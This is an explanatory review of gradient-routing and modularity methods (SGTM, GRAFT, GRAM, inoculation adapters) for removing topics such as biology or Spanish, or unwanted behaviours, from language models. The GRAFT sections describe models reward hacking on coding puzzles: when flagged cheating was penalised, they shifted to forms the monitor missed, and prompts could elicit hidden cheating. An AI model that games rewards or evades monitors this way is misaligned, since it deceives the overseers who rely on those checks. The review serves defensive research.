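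The same arithmetic helps explain why SGTM can work with AdamW. In the toy models described earlier, every gradient came from forget data, so ordinary Adam cancelled the masks. Here, English stories also train the rest of the network, which keeps AdamW's divisor for those weights from shrinking along with the masked Spanish gradients.

### Switching the module off on English stories

Apart from the gradient masks, the module might specialise because of when it was switched on. During training, it was on for all of the Spanish stories but off for a quarter of the English ones, so the network could rely on it for Spanish but not for English. This would favour using the module mainly for Spanish even without the masks.

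Switching the module off also affects the English side of the gradient comparison. If the rest of the network must predict English equally well with and without the module, the easiest solution is for the module to contribute almost nothing on English text. The gradient of a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activity, so a module that is inactive on English also gets small gradients from it.

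Shilov and colleagues do not report gradient norms for a network without routing. Comparing Spanish with English inside one network partly makes up for this, because 64 neurons in each of 12 blocks are unlikely to have larger gradients on Spanish by chance. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the masks from that of switching the module off. A more useful control would keep all three streams and remove only the gradient masks. If the module in that control also had larger gradients on Spanish, the gradient norms would be evidence about the effect of switching the module off rather than about routing.

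Both causes lead to real specialisation, and either could produce absorption. The distinction may not matter much to a developer who wants to remove Spanish, but it does matter for the claim that routing a limited set of labelled examples is what attracts the unlabelled ones.

### Large gradients and stored features

A large gradient means that the loss on an example is sensitive to a parameter, but training may still store nothing there. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the gradient is $(\hat{y}-y)\,m$ for the module's output weight $a$ and $(\hat{y}-y)\,r$ for $b$, which belongs to the rest. Let $m=3$ and $r=1$, and suppose the prediction is 0.1 too high on one example and 0.1 too low on the next. The gradients for $a$ are then 0.3 and −0.3, so the two updates cancel and the module learns nothing, even though its gradient is three times as large as that of the rest on both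 examples.

Training on stories one at a time produces much of this kind of noise, especially near the end of training, when the average gradient is small but individual gradients are not. A module that already holds most of the network's Spanish will then have large gradients on Spanish text simply because the predictions depend on it. In that case the gradient norms measure what the module is used for, which is closer to localisation than to absorption.

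Shilov and colleagues noticed a similar mismatch in their results. The rest of the network received gradients of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English, yet it learned very little from 20% unlabelled Spanish. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, and leave this for future work. One could test this idea by averaging the gradients over many Spanish stories before taking the norm, so that contributions in opposite directions cancel.

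The rest of the network responds similarly to both languages, which also leaves open what role inoculation plays. If the module reduces the error on Spanish, the rest of the network should receive smaller gradients than it would without the module. Measuring those gradients on the same Spanish stories with the module on and off would test this, although any disruption from switching the module off would also affect the difference.

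Ward and colleagues later called the gradient evidence suggestive, and they did not find as strong a separation in their own exploratory experiments. Leakage is better evidence for absorption in the broad sense, because it at least measures how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled data.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the Spanish study, the researchers knew the correct label for every story and hid some of the labels at random. A second study used imperfect labels from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's own topic classifier assigned each article to a subject. Articles on biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget data. Biology also appears in articles on other subjects, and those passages were unlabelled forget data.

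One experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general topics such as history and culture, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. The same was true at any given loss on the three neighbouring subjects. Repeating the experiment with military articles as the forget data produced a similar pattern.

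The table converts final losses into compute. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. The filtered models have negative figures on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps and used the freed time to train on other articles.

| Method | General topics | Neighbouring subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
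| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| SGTM after ablation | 5% | 38% | 99% |

SGTM's penalty on general topics is 5% in this analysis, though Shilov and colleagues put it at 6% elsewhere. This is small compared with the loss of biology knowledge, so general damage alone cannot explain the result.

SGTM raised losses moderately across many biology tokens, without a long tail of extreme values. The higher average loss therefore did not come from a few very improbable tokens, like the word "tree", which the ablated model avoided in the children's-stories experiment. An increase of that kind could have left most of the biology knowledge intact. The ablated model also relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models did.

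SGTM trained on all the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter removed, most of them without masks, but it ended up worse at biology than the model trained on the strictly filtered data. Absorption could explain this if the module took up the biology in those articles, and perhaps the traces of biology in general articles.

If so, the module absorbed much else too. The model trained with the weak filter also saw the neighbouring subjects, but its shortfall on them was only 7%, against 38% for SGTM. Some of that difference may come from missing biology that a medical article needs, which absorption ought to remove. The rest would come from missing medicine or chemistry that the developers wanted to keep, but loss figures can't separate the two.

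### A module that learned little biology

The intact model's performance makes the Wikipedia result harder to explain by absorption. With the module still in place, SGTM's shortfall on biology was 85%, meaning that the whole network performed only about as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The weak filter's model, which never trained on an article labelled as biology, performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 5%. On the logarithmic scale Shilov and colleagues used to fit their curves, the intact SGTM model closed a little more than a third of the gap between the weak filter and an ordinary model.

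Absorption in the broad sense should be weak here, because a module that predicts biology poorly leaves much of the error for the rest of the network to learn from. The module could still attract a larger share of each update, which is absorption in the narrow sense, or ablation could have damaged performance on biology more than on general topics.

Shilov and colleagues also tried a less strict version, in which the module had 256 neurons per block and labelled biology could also update the embeddings and the neurons' output weights. The intact model learned biology much better, with a shortfall of 30%, but the shortfall after ablation was 88%, so this version removed less biology than the weak filter. Developers who want a capable model for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else would need both a small shortfall before ablation and a large one after it.

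### Comparing networks with and without SGTM

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) includes a comparison model trained without SGTM, which the gradient analysis lacks. It repeats the Wikipedia set-up with six models, which used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps and trained normally before that. It compares the internal states of the final layer on articles about biology, neighbouring subjects and everything else, without ablating the module.

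The more SGTM a model received, the further its states for biology moved from those for general topics. Its states for neighbouring subjects also moved away from those for general topics, by about a quarter to a third as much, although SGTM had treated neighbouring subjects and general topics the same way. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain unlabelled biology.

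The neighbouring subjects could also have moved because they share words and concepts with biology, as "Oregon" probably moved with "California" in the 2024 experiment. Both the module and the rest of the intact network contribute to the measured states, so the measurements do not show which parameters learned from the medical articles. The comparison model had neither gradient masks nor a module that switched off, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

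Most of the separation appeared between the models that used SGTM for the last 40% of training and those that used it for the last 60%. One possible reason is that biology features that have already formed across the network do not readily move into a module. The learning rate also matters, because it followed a falling cosine curve. If it fell to zero, the last 40% of steps would account for about an eighth of the learning rate summed over training, compared with about a third for the last 60%.

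Wybitul and colleagues placed all the SGTM steps at the end because they expected absorption to separate biology strongly if even a few of the steps were scattered throughout training. They did not train models that way, so the prediction remains untested.

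## What happens when the behaviour is learned in reinforcement learning or fine-tuning?

In the Spanish and Wikipedia studies, the researchers chose the training text in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so unlabelled forget data exist only if the model tries something unwanted that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning on models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters, and in fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of examples.

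### Two adapters on a frozen model

GRAFT adds two adapters of equal size, a forget adapter and a retain adapter, to every layer of a frozen language model. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together increase the parameter count by about 0.7%. The forget adapter is the target module, and the frozen model and the retain adapter make up the rest of the network.

During training, the model attempts each task with both adapters on, and a monitor flags some of the attempts that cheat. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter. For flagged attempts, the gradient is doubled to make up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty.

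During training, the model also receives anchor updates with only the retain adapter on, usually on related tasks where it cannot cheat. The developers delete the forget adapter after training.

### An experiment with nothing to absorb

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by writing short programs. It could also earn the reward by cheating in any of three ways. The monitor flagged every instance of one form and none of the other two. Preliminary fine-tuning had left the model cheating on 4.7% of attempts, with 2.0% of attempts using the flagged form.

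Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model cheat in the flagged form on most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts instead, that form disappeared, but the model learned one of the unflagged forms and used it on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor could have wrongly concluded that the model did not cheat.

With GRAFT, the model used the flagged form on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6%. The ablated model's puzzle solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the model's rate before reinforcement learning. The no-routing control still cheated on about 22% of attempts after ablation, so splitting capacity between the adapters cannot explain GRAFT's result.

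The masks can account for this result, because every instance of the flagged form had a label. The unflagged forms never rose above their starting rates, so there was almost no unlabelled cheating for the forget adapter to absorb. The run with a penalty supports Ward and colleagues' explanation, pre-empted exploration, since the same model learned an unflagged form once the flagged one no longer brought a reward.

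GRAFT's advantage also depended on the environment. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both honest solutions and cheating.

Ward and colleagues then tested the trained models on two other sets of programming tasks, adapted from LeetCode and HumanEval, where cheating was also possible. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model cheated. The control's last two figures are sums of the rates that Ward and colleagues list for separate kinds of cheating.

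| Model | Training puzzles | LeetCode tasks | HumanEval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38 | 39.6 | 8.7 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| No-routing control, one adapter deleted | about 22 | 24.5 | 3.0 |

Most of the extra cheating on the LeetCode tasks took a form that the training puzzles did not allow. The forget adapter had therefore learned something broader than the one form the monitor flagged, as the first step of the broad account of absorption requires. However, the no-routing control also cheated more on these tasks, so this broader learning does not depend on routing. It also did not extend to most of the tasks that looked less like the training puzzles. In four of five such versions, GRAFT with both adapters on cheated about as often as the original model. These results do not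 test the later steps of the account, because training included no unlabelled examples of the new form.

### Cheating that the monitor misses

Six smaller environments included the unlabelled examples that the main experiment lacked. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on tasks such as adding numbers, sorting lists and answering simple questions. In one environment, the model says what colour an object is and can earn a small bonus by adding any of four filler words. The monitor recognises three but misses "indeed". In every environment, half the prompts allow no cheating.

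When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged cheating or left it out of training, the model switched almost entirely to unflagged cheating. With GRAFT, the intact model never learned to distinguish flagged from unflagged cheating. Both were rare after ablation, but both remained in the control without routing.

In some of these environments, the model kept producing unflagged cheats throughout training. These cheats earned the full reward and updated both adapters, yet the ablated model rarely used them, so pre-empted exploration cannot explain the result. This supports absorption in the broad sense, but it doesn't show whether the updates were smaller or whether a smaller share of each went to the retain adapter.

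The anchor updates make the result harder to interpret. In these environments, they made up a fifth of all attempts and used the same tasks as the main training, with a penalty of 2 for flagged cheating. They therefore trained the retain adapter directly against flagged cheating, but not against unflagged cheating, which still earned the bonus.

Without the anchor updates, the model also cheated little on average, but its performance on the real task fell to nearly zero in two environments and below the original model's in a third. Whatever stops a model from doing the task may also stop it from cheating. In a cleaner version, the only anchors were prompts that allowed no cheating. The ablated model then did not cheat at all, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt, and it still improved at the task.

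Ward and colleagues also mention that in some small environments, the ablated model's cheating declined only after the combined reward had levelled off. The retain adapter must have learned some cheating by then, and later lost it or learned to counteract it. Inoculation and narrow absorption cannot undo earlier learning, but the penalty in the anchor updates could, as could another penalty in this training that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

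### When most of the cheating has no label

In one environment, the result depended heavily on which forms of cheating the monitor flagged. Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged forms in three of the six environments. GRAFT still mostly removed the cheating in two of them, but in the addition task the ablated model cheated about 60% of the time.

They explain that in the two successful cases a substantial part of the cheating still had labels after the swap. The rates before training are consistent with this explanation. In the addition task, the flagged form's share of the cheating fell from 81% before the swap to 19% after it. In the other two tasks, its share after the swap was 41% and 67%.

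But the starting share cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT worked in the question-answering task with the filler words, where only about 20% of the initial cheating was in a flagged form. The share may change during training. If the model settles on an unflagged form early, it will rarely produce the flagged one, so the forget adapter will get few labelled examples and pre-empted exploration will work against the method.

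Ward and colleagues tuned the environments so that ordinary training led to a high rate of flagged cheating. They did not choose the split between forms of cheating to favour GRAFT, but the high rate gives the forget adapter plenty of labelled examples, so the six successes may not generalise to environments where flagged cheating is rarer.

In a separate test, the monitor flagged detectable cheats at random, each with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. GRAFT led to less cheating than a reward penalty at every probability, and often reduced cheating considerably even at 0.1, although it often did worse on the real task.

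Random gaps in flagging are informative because the flagged and unflagged examples show the same behaviour. Learning from the flagged examples therefore makes the unflagged ones more common, so pre-empted exploration cannot protect the retain adapter from them.

The toy models from earlier give a rough idea of what to expect. With doubled updates on labelled examples, the additive model's module grows in proportion to $1+p$ and the rest in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction labelled. The rest therefore ends at:

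$$r = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

At $p=0.1$, an equal split leaves 0.45, barely below the 0.5 that remains with no labels. The product model, in which features reinforce themselves, leaves 0.32. A large benefit from 10% labels would fit self-reinforcement better than an equal split.

Here too, the anchor penalty could explain the result. A cheat that the monitor flags one time in ten lowers the reward by 0.2 on average in an anchor update, while a single filler word raises it by only 0.1. The retain adapter could therefore learn to avoid adding one such word from the penalty alone.

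### Fine-tuning a larger model

The experiment with Qwen3-32B rules out pre-empted exploration, because the examples were fixed in advance. They came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of long attempts by leading language models at programming tasks. Half of the examples contained cheating. A random 20% of those were labelled, and the other 80% could update both adapters. Anchor updates used a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including some examples of cheating.

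Ward and colleagues tested each model on 99 new tasks that it could pass by cheating, with and without a prompt to look for a way to cheat. They trained only one model per method. A separate language model judged whether each attempt involved cheating.

| Method | Cheating without the prompt | Cheating with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GRAFT | Under about 5% | 0% |
| No-routing control | Under about 5% | About 80% |
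| Perfect filtering | Under about 5% | About 30% |
| No further training | Under about 5% | About 30% |

Without the prompt, the no-routing control looked as good as GRAFT and solved more tasks honestly. Only ordinary training and data filtering, which left in all the unlabelled cheats, did clearly worse. A developer who compared GRAFT only with data filtering might have attributed GRAFT's better result to absorption, although deleting an adapter trained without routing had the same effect.

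The eliciting prompt revealed that the control had learned a good deal of cheating that it did not normally show, perhaps because of the capacity split described earlier. Under the same prompt, GRAFT cheated on none of the 99 tasks, and Ward and colleagues found no sign in its attempts that it had tried to. Its rate of honest solutions matched that of perfect filtering.

Zero cheats in 99 tasks, with one attempt at each, rules out a true rate of 30% but not one of 2% or 3%. The result is clear for this model, though a second training run might turn out differently.

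### Why the rate fell to zero

If the forget adapter had absorbed everything there was to learn from the unlabelled cheats, the retain adapter would have learned only from honest examples. The ablated model should then have cheated on about 30% of tasks under the prompt, as the model with perfect filtering did, rather than on none. This is an inference from Ward and colleagues' figures, and they do not draw it themselves.

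Deleting the forget adapter cannot have removed the original model's tendency to follow the prompt, because that tendency was in the frozen parameters. The ablated model differs from the original only in having the retain adapter, which must therefore have suppressed the cheating.

Offsetting could have taught it to do so. Consider a point in an attempt where the model could either cheat or continue honestly, and let 1 stand for cheating and 0 for honesty. About 10% of the training examples are labelled cheats, 40% are unlabelled cheats and 50% are honest. In the additive model with prediction $z=r+f$ and doubled updates on labelled cheats, the average changes are:

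$$\frac{dr}{dt} = 0.4(1-z)-0.5z = 0.4-0.9z$$

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 0.6(1-z)-0.5z = 0.6-1.1z$$

The rest of the network stops changing only at $z=0.44$, the proportion of cheating among the examples that update it. The module stops at $z=0.55$, because it also learns from the labelled cheats. The prediction settles at 0.5, where both are still changing, because $f$ keeps rising and $r$ keeps falling at the same rate.

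The tendency to cheat in the rest of the network starts at zero, rises to about 0.15, then falls below zero and keeps falling. In a long enough run, deleting the module would leave a network that resists cheating more than one trained only on honest examples. Anchor updates on 1% of the unlabelled data counteract this fall, but in this model they would stop it only near −10.

A real language model is far more complicated, and its training would end long before that point. But the calculation shows that ordinary masks of zero, with no negative weights, can make the rest of the network suppress the behaviour. This suppression arises in the additive model without any absorption in the narrow sense, since every unlabelled update still divides equally. We therefore cannot infer from the 0% result how much the forget adapter absorbed.

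The choice of eliciting prompt may also have helped GRAFT. Terminal Wrench's cheating examples were produced with the same prompt, which Ward and colleagues removed before training and restored for the test. The examples probably kept traces of the role that the prompt assigns, so the retain adapter may have learned to resist that role specifically. A different kind of prompt could be more successful at eliciting cheating.

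Complete resistance is not necessarily desirable either. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to cheat when told to may simply be failing to follow instructions, and they present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

### Adapters that stay frozen

If a frozen module can protect the rest of the network, protection does not require the module to absorb updates. Zhou, Lu and colleagues built such a module before GRAFT existed, in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a small adapter on 100 harmful answers while keeping a 7-billion-parameter chat model frozen. They then froze the adapter, left it on and trained the model itself on up to 1,000 other harmful examples before switching the adapter off.

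After ordinary fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples, an average of 55% of answers to harmful requests received the worst score from an automated judge. With the frozen adapter, none did. When the training data also included a new, harmless task, the model learned that task perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation, which later work calls inoculation, is that the model has only small errors left to learn from when the adapter is on. The original model also scored 0%, so their test could not have shown suppression below that level. Protection weakened when they fine-tuned at five times the learning rate used to make the adapter, and a new adapter made at the higher rate largely restored it.

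In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed the approach for cases where every example shows both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, trained a second adapter on the mixed examples with both adapters active, and kept only the second. They tested this in nine settings across five model families.

On average, inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than the other methods, but they also weakened the wanted trait. The confidence intervals were too wide to determine the size of the adapters' advantage over the best alternatives.

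One setting involved a new skill instead of a tendency. A 70-billion-parameter model was trained on French text in which a cipher had replaced every letter. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to write French but did not reliably learn the cipher.

In one control, a random frozen adapter with weights of the same overall size gave no protection, so disturbing the network is not enough. In another, an adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait somewhat in several settings, though significantly less than the inoculation adapter did. In most settings the inoculation adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, which fits the idea that it leaves the network less to learn.

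The unrelated adapter also reduced the wanted trait, although it carried neither trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the second adapter may have learned both traits in a form that works only while the first adapter is present. They propose that a similar dependence is one reason inoculation adapters succeed. Whatever the second adapter still learns of the unwanted trait may rely on the first adapter and stop working once that adapter is removed.

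The same could happen in GRAFT. The eliciting prompt did not bring back any cheating hidden in this way, but a short round of further training might.

### Does GRAFT's advantage over a frozen adapter show absorption?

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment. For the inoculation adapter, they trained the forget adapter on the labelled cheats, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the unlabelled data. GRAFT did better than this method. As noted earlier, letting the module keep learning can help even if it never receives more than half of an update.

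The frozen adapter also had much less training data than GRAFT's forget adapter. It learned only from the labelled cheats, while the forget adapter could also learn from four times as many unlabelled ones. If the frozen adapter overfitted the labelled examples, it would predict the unlabelled cheats less well and leave more for the retain adapter to learn.

Offsetting could give GRAFT the same advantage in score without more absorption. In the additive model, a module trained only on cheating learns to output 1. Once it is frozen, the rest of the network settles at $0.44-1=-0.56$, where the combined prediction matches the share of cheating in the unlabelled data. Under GRAFT, the only stopping point for the rest of the network is the distant one set by the anchor updates, so a long enough run suppresses cheating more strongly than training with a frozen module does.

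One confound favours the frozen adapter, which already produces cheating when the retain adapter starts to learn, whereas GRAFT's forget adapter starts with no effect. GRAFT did better despite this disadvantage, which is mildly encouraging, but with only one training run per method, it would be unwise to rely on the comparison.

Ward and colleagues are similarly cautious and call their evidence for absorption weak. In the exploratory runs mentioned earlier, which used small environments, the two adapters' gradient norms did not differ much.

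GRAFT should be better than SGTM for detecting such a separation, because its two adapters have the same size and design. The weak separation in GRAFT is therefore some evidence against narrow absorption. However, Ward and colleagues did not publish the measurements, and updates might differ in direction even if their sizes are similar.

### Starting the adapters in different places

Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent experiment that used no labels on the model's attempts. It used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and programming problems whose grading could be cheated. The labels were instead meant to come from a steering vector, the average difference between the model's internal states on written examples of cheating solutions and of honest ones.

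Routing by this vector appeared to remove all cheating, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The training had included cheating solutions from another source to speed up learning, and almost any meaningful vector could distinguish these from the model's own attempts. Without the added solutions, steering vectors were too imprecise to supply the labels.

The author then removed the masks and used the written examples only to set the starting values of two LoRA adapters, one inclined towards cheating and the other away from it. Both adapters trained on every attempt. The full model cheated on 52.9% of test problems. Resetting the cheating adapter to its starting values reduced this to 19.5%, a relative fall of about 63%.

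In principle, this directly tests whether features reinforce themselves. In the product model with no labels, a module whose factors start twice as large as those of the rest keeps that ratio throughout training. Its output is then four times that of the rest, and ablating it leaves 0.2. The additive model keeps only the initial difference between the outputs, so with starting outputs of 0.04 and 0.01, ablation would leave 0.485.

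The control makes the result much less impressive. When the starting directions were reversed, the ablated model cheated on about 22% of problems and solved 15% honestly, compared with 19.5% and 17.2% with the original directions. Most of the 63% reduction may therefore come from removing half of what the model had learned, regardless of how the adapters started. The small remaining difference could reflect absorption, but runs of 30 training steps on one model are too little to establish it.

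## How are gradient-based methods for modularity evaluated?

Every experiment described so far compares an ablated network with another network. The conclusion depends on the choice of comparison network and the unit of comparison, and either choice can make general damage look like clean removal. GRAM, a method from Roland and colleagues that uses a shared core and a small module for each restricted topic, is a useful example because its evaluation uses most of the common measures.

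### Forget loss and retain loss

The basic measures are the loss on forget data, which should be high after ablation, and the loss on retain data, which should stay low. Neither is very informative alone. For example, forget loss is also very high in an untrained network or one that ablation has broken.

Shilov and colleagues plot forget loss against retain loss throughout training and compare methods at equal retain loss. This corrects for slow learning, because a network that only learns more slowly is at an earlier point on the same curve as a faster one. It doesn't fully correct for damage from ablation, which may raise the two losses in a different proportion than undertraining does. In Cloud and colleagues' virology experiment, ablation hurt performance on general text more than on virology.

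Logit calibration, described earlier, fits one number per token using forget data, so it acts like a very weak relearning attack. If it lowers the forget loss, the uncalibrated loss overstated the removal. A loss that stays high rules out only shallow suppression, in which tokens become improbable in every context.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of whether a model can help with a dangerous task, which is what developers care about. Shilov and colleagues used loss because their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

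### Compute ratio

A gap of 0.2 nats can be large on one kind of text and small on another. The compute ratio converts a loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. Roland and colleagues train a baseline, an ordinary transformer, on all the data. They record its loss on each dataset about 100 times along the way and fit a curve for the loss after $s$ steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

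Solving for $s$ gives the number of baseline steps that correspond to any loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The compute ratio of a model is this number for the model's loss, divided by the same number for the baseline's final loss.

Suppose that $A=10$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $s_0=0$, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is about 3.98. An ablated model with a loss of 4.2 corresponds to $(10/4.2)^{10}\approx 5{,}850$ steps, so its compute ratio is 0.59, meaning that it predicts this text as well as the baseline did 59% of the way through training. On a dataset where $\alpha=0.2$ and the baseline's final loss is the same, a loss of 4.2 would give a ratio of 0.77. The shortfalls in the Wikipedia experiment are one minus this ratio, so a shortfall of 38% corresponds to a ratio of 0.62.

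A competent model cannot get close to a ratio of 0 on removed topics, which Roland and colleagues describe as ideal. In their study of children's stories, filtered models, which had never trained on the removed topic, still averaged 0.78 on it, because much of what helps to predict other stories also helps to predict stories about, for example, aliens. A ratio of 0.77 after ablation can therefore be a complete success, but a filtered model is needed for comparison to show this.

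### Filtering as the reference

The usual reference is a filtered model because, with complete labels, it never trains on the forget data, so any ability it has on the topic comes from other data. The aim is to match its performance on the forget data, since a network that does worse has probably lost more than what it learned from that data.

The stories study used two million stories on 48 topics, four of them restricted. Filtering took five training runs, one on the 44 general topics alone and four that each added one restricted topic. GRAM took one run of a 26-million-parameter model, after which the researchers could delete any of its four modules. They also tested training LoRA adapters on a filtered model, fully fine-tuning copies of a filtered model, and MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible in its predictions on the text it should forget.

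The table gives compute ratios averaged over three runs. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | General topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
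| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

DEMix has by far the lowest ratio on removed topics, but only because it performs poorly on everything. The LoRA model's ratio of 0.69 probably reflects a milder form of the same problem. All the single-run methods had the same total compute, and the LoRA model's base received less training because some of that compute went to the adapters.

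GRAM comes very close to filtering in every column, but a further experiment suggests that on removed topics this is partly because two errors cancel. Roland and colleagues varied, from 0 to 1, the probability that a story on a restricted topic also updates the core. The main study used 0.3.

At 0, the core never learns from restricted stories, just like a filtered model, yet it scored 0.69 on them, against 0.78 for the filtered model. Something unrelated to the topics therefore lowers the GRAM core's score, perhaps its smaller number of neurons (1,856 per layer against 2,048). At 0.3, the core learns a little from restricted stories, and its score rises to match the filtered model's. Some of that rise is general improvement, since the score on general topics also rose, from 0.90 to 0.94. Still, the experiment weakens the earlier inference, drawn from a single topic, that the core kept no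 benefit from its updates on restricted stories.

When every restricted story updates the core as well as the module (a setting of 1), the gradient masks no longer protect the core. The module still runs only on its own topic and on some general stories. In this case, ablation gave a ratio of 0.89, about halfway between 1 for the baseline and 0.78 for filtering. Choosing when the module runs may therefore account for much of the removal by itself.

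### Specialist knowledge at 800 million parameters

A second study used real text. The general data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

GRAM and the LoRA adapters both nearly matched filtering on general text and on kept and removed domains, while fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. The LoRA base model trained only on general data and stayed frozen while the adapters learned the restricted domains, so the base needed no protection from unlabelled examples. Since this design did about as well as GRAM, absorption is not needed to explain the results with complete labels.

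Roland and colleagues also swapped the module designs in a 100-million-parameter model, using LoRA adapters for GRAM and separate neurons for the fine-tuning method. The scores barely changed. Ward and colleagues had found that LoRA adapters localised behaviour less well, possibly because their experiments included unlabelled examples.

### Compute cost

Producing five versions of a model with different restricted knowledge requires five training runs with filtering, but only one with GRAM or LoRA. To make this comparison fair, Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training, since each active module adds compute to a step. They multiplied the planned training length by $F_{\text{base}}/F_{\text{routed}}$, where $F_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's compute and $F_{\text{routed}}$ is the compute GRAM would use over that planned length.

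The fivefold saving applies only when a developer wants five versions of a model. A developer who needs only one safe model can filter the data and train once, so GRAM saves nothing in that case. The comparison also leaves out the engineering work of routing gradients in a large training run, which Roland and colleagues expect to be significant.

### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

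Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. They kept virology and removed the other three domains. The compute ratio on the removed domains fell as model size increased for filtering, GRAM and LoRA, while general performance stayed close to the baseline's.

They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can also learn. A larger model goes on to learn material specific to each subject, and a filtered model misses that part.

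Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even as the ratio falls. A ratio of 0.7 at 50 million parameters would match a model of that size trained on about 0.7 billion tokens, while a ratio of 0.3 at 5 billion parameters would match a model of that size trained on about 30 billion tokens. If the concern is whether a model can help someone build a weapon, its absolute level of ability matters more than the ratio.

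There was only one run at each of the two largest sizes, so these points are also less certain than the rest.

### Performance with the module on

Deleting a virology module shows little if the network never learned much virology. This was a problem for SGTM, Shilov and colleagues' method, in its Wikipedia experiments. GRAM did not have this problem at 800 million parameters, where its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on. Gradually reducing the module's output lowered this ratio smoothly and left general performance unchanged.

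However, the score with the module on depends on details of training. Large training runs often add up gradients from several small batches before each update. In most of the scaling runs, the small batches for each GRAM update all came from the same kind of data, whereas each baseline update combined different kinds. When Roland and colleagues mixed the data for GRAM too, in a 200-million-parameter model, its ratio on the kept domain rose from 0.75 to 1.11. The ratio on removed domains hardly changed (0.70 and 0.69).

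At smaller sizes, they had compensated for this by showing GRAM the restricted data three or four times as often. They kept that setting after switching to mixed batches at 5 billion parameters, and they believe this made GRAM's virology score too high at that size.

Four modules allow 16 combinations, and developers may want several modules on at once. GRAM did as well on virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained on labelled data with all four on. Adding several LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every domain.

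Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation. One possible reason is that GRAM sometimes runs a random module on general text, which trains the modules not to interfere with it. In the stories study, a network trained without this step had a general-topic ratio of 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a module was on for every general story during training, the network came to depend on the modules, and the ratio after ablation fell to 0.79.

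### Removing half of the labels

When labels are incomplete, data filtering no longer sets an upper limit on how well a gradient-based method can perform, because the filtered model trains normally on the examples the labels missed. A model trained on perfectly filtered data is still the right target, but only researchers who started with complete labels and hid some of them can train one.

Roland and colleagues tested this with 400-million-parameter models and the same four specialist domains, hiding half the labels. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general data, so the main model trained on it in full. GRAM kept the core and all four modules on for unlabelled text and updated all of them.

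After all the modules were deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99, so general damage is unlikely to explain the 0.25 gap on the restricted domains.

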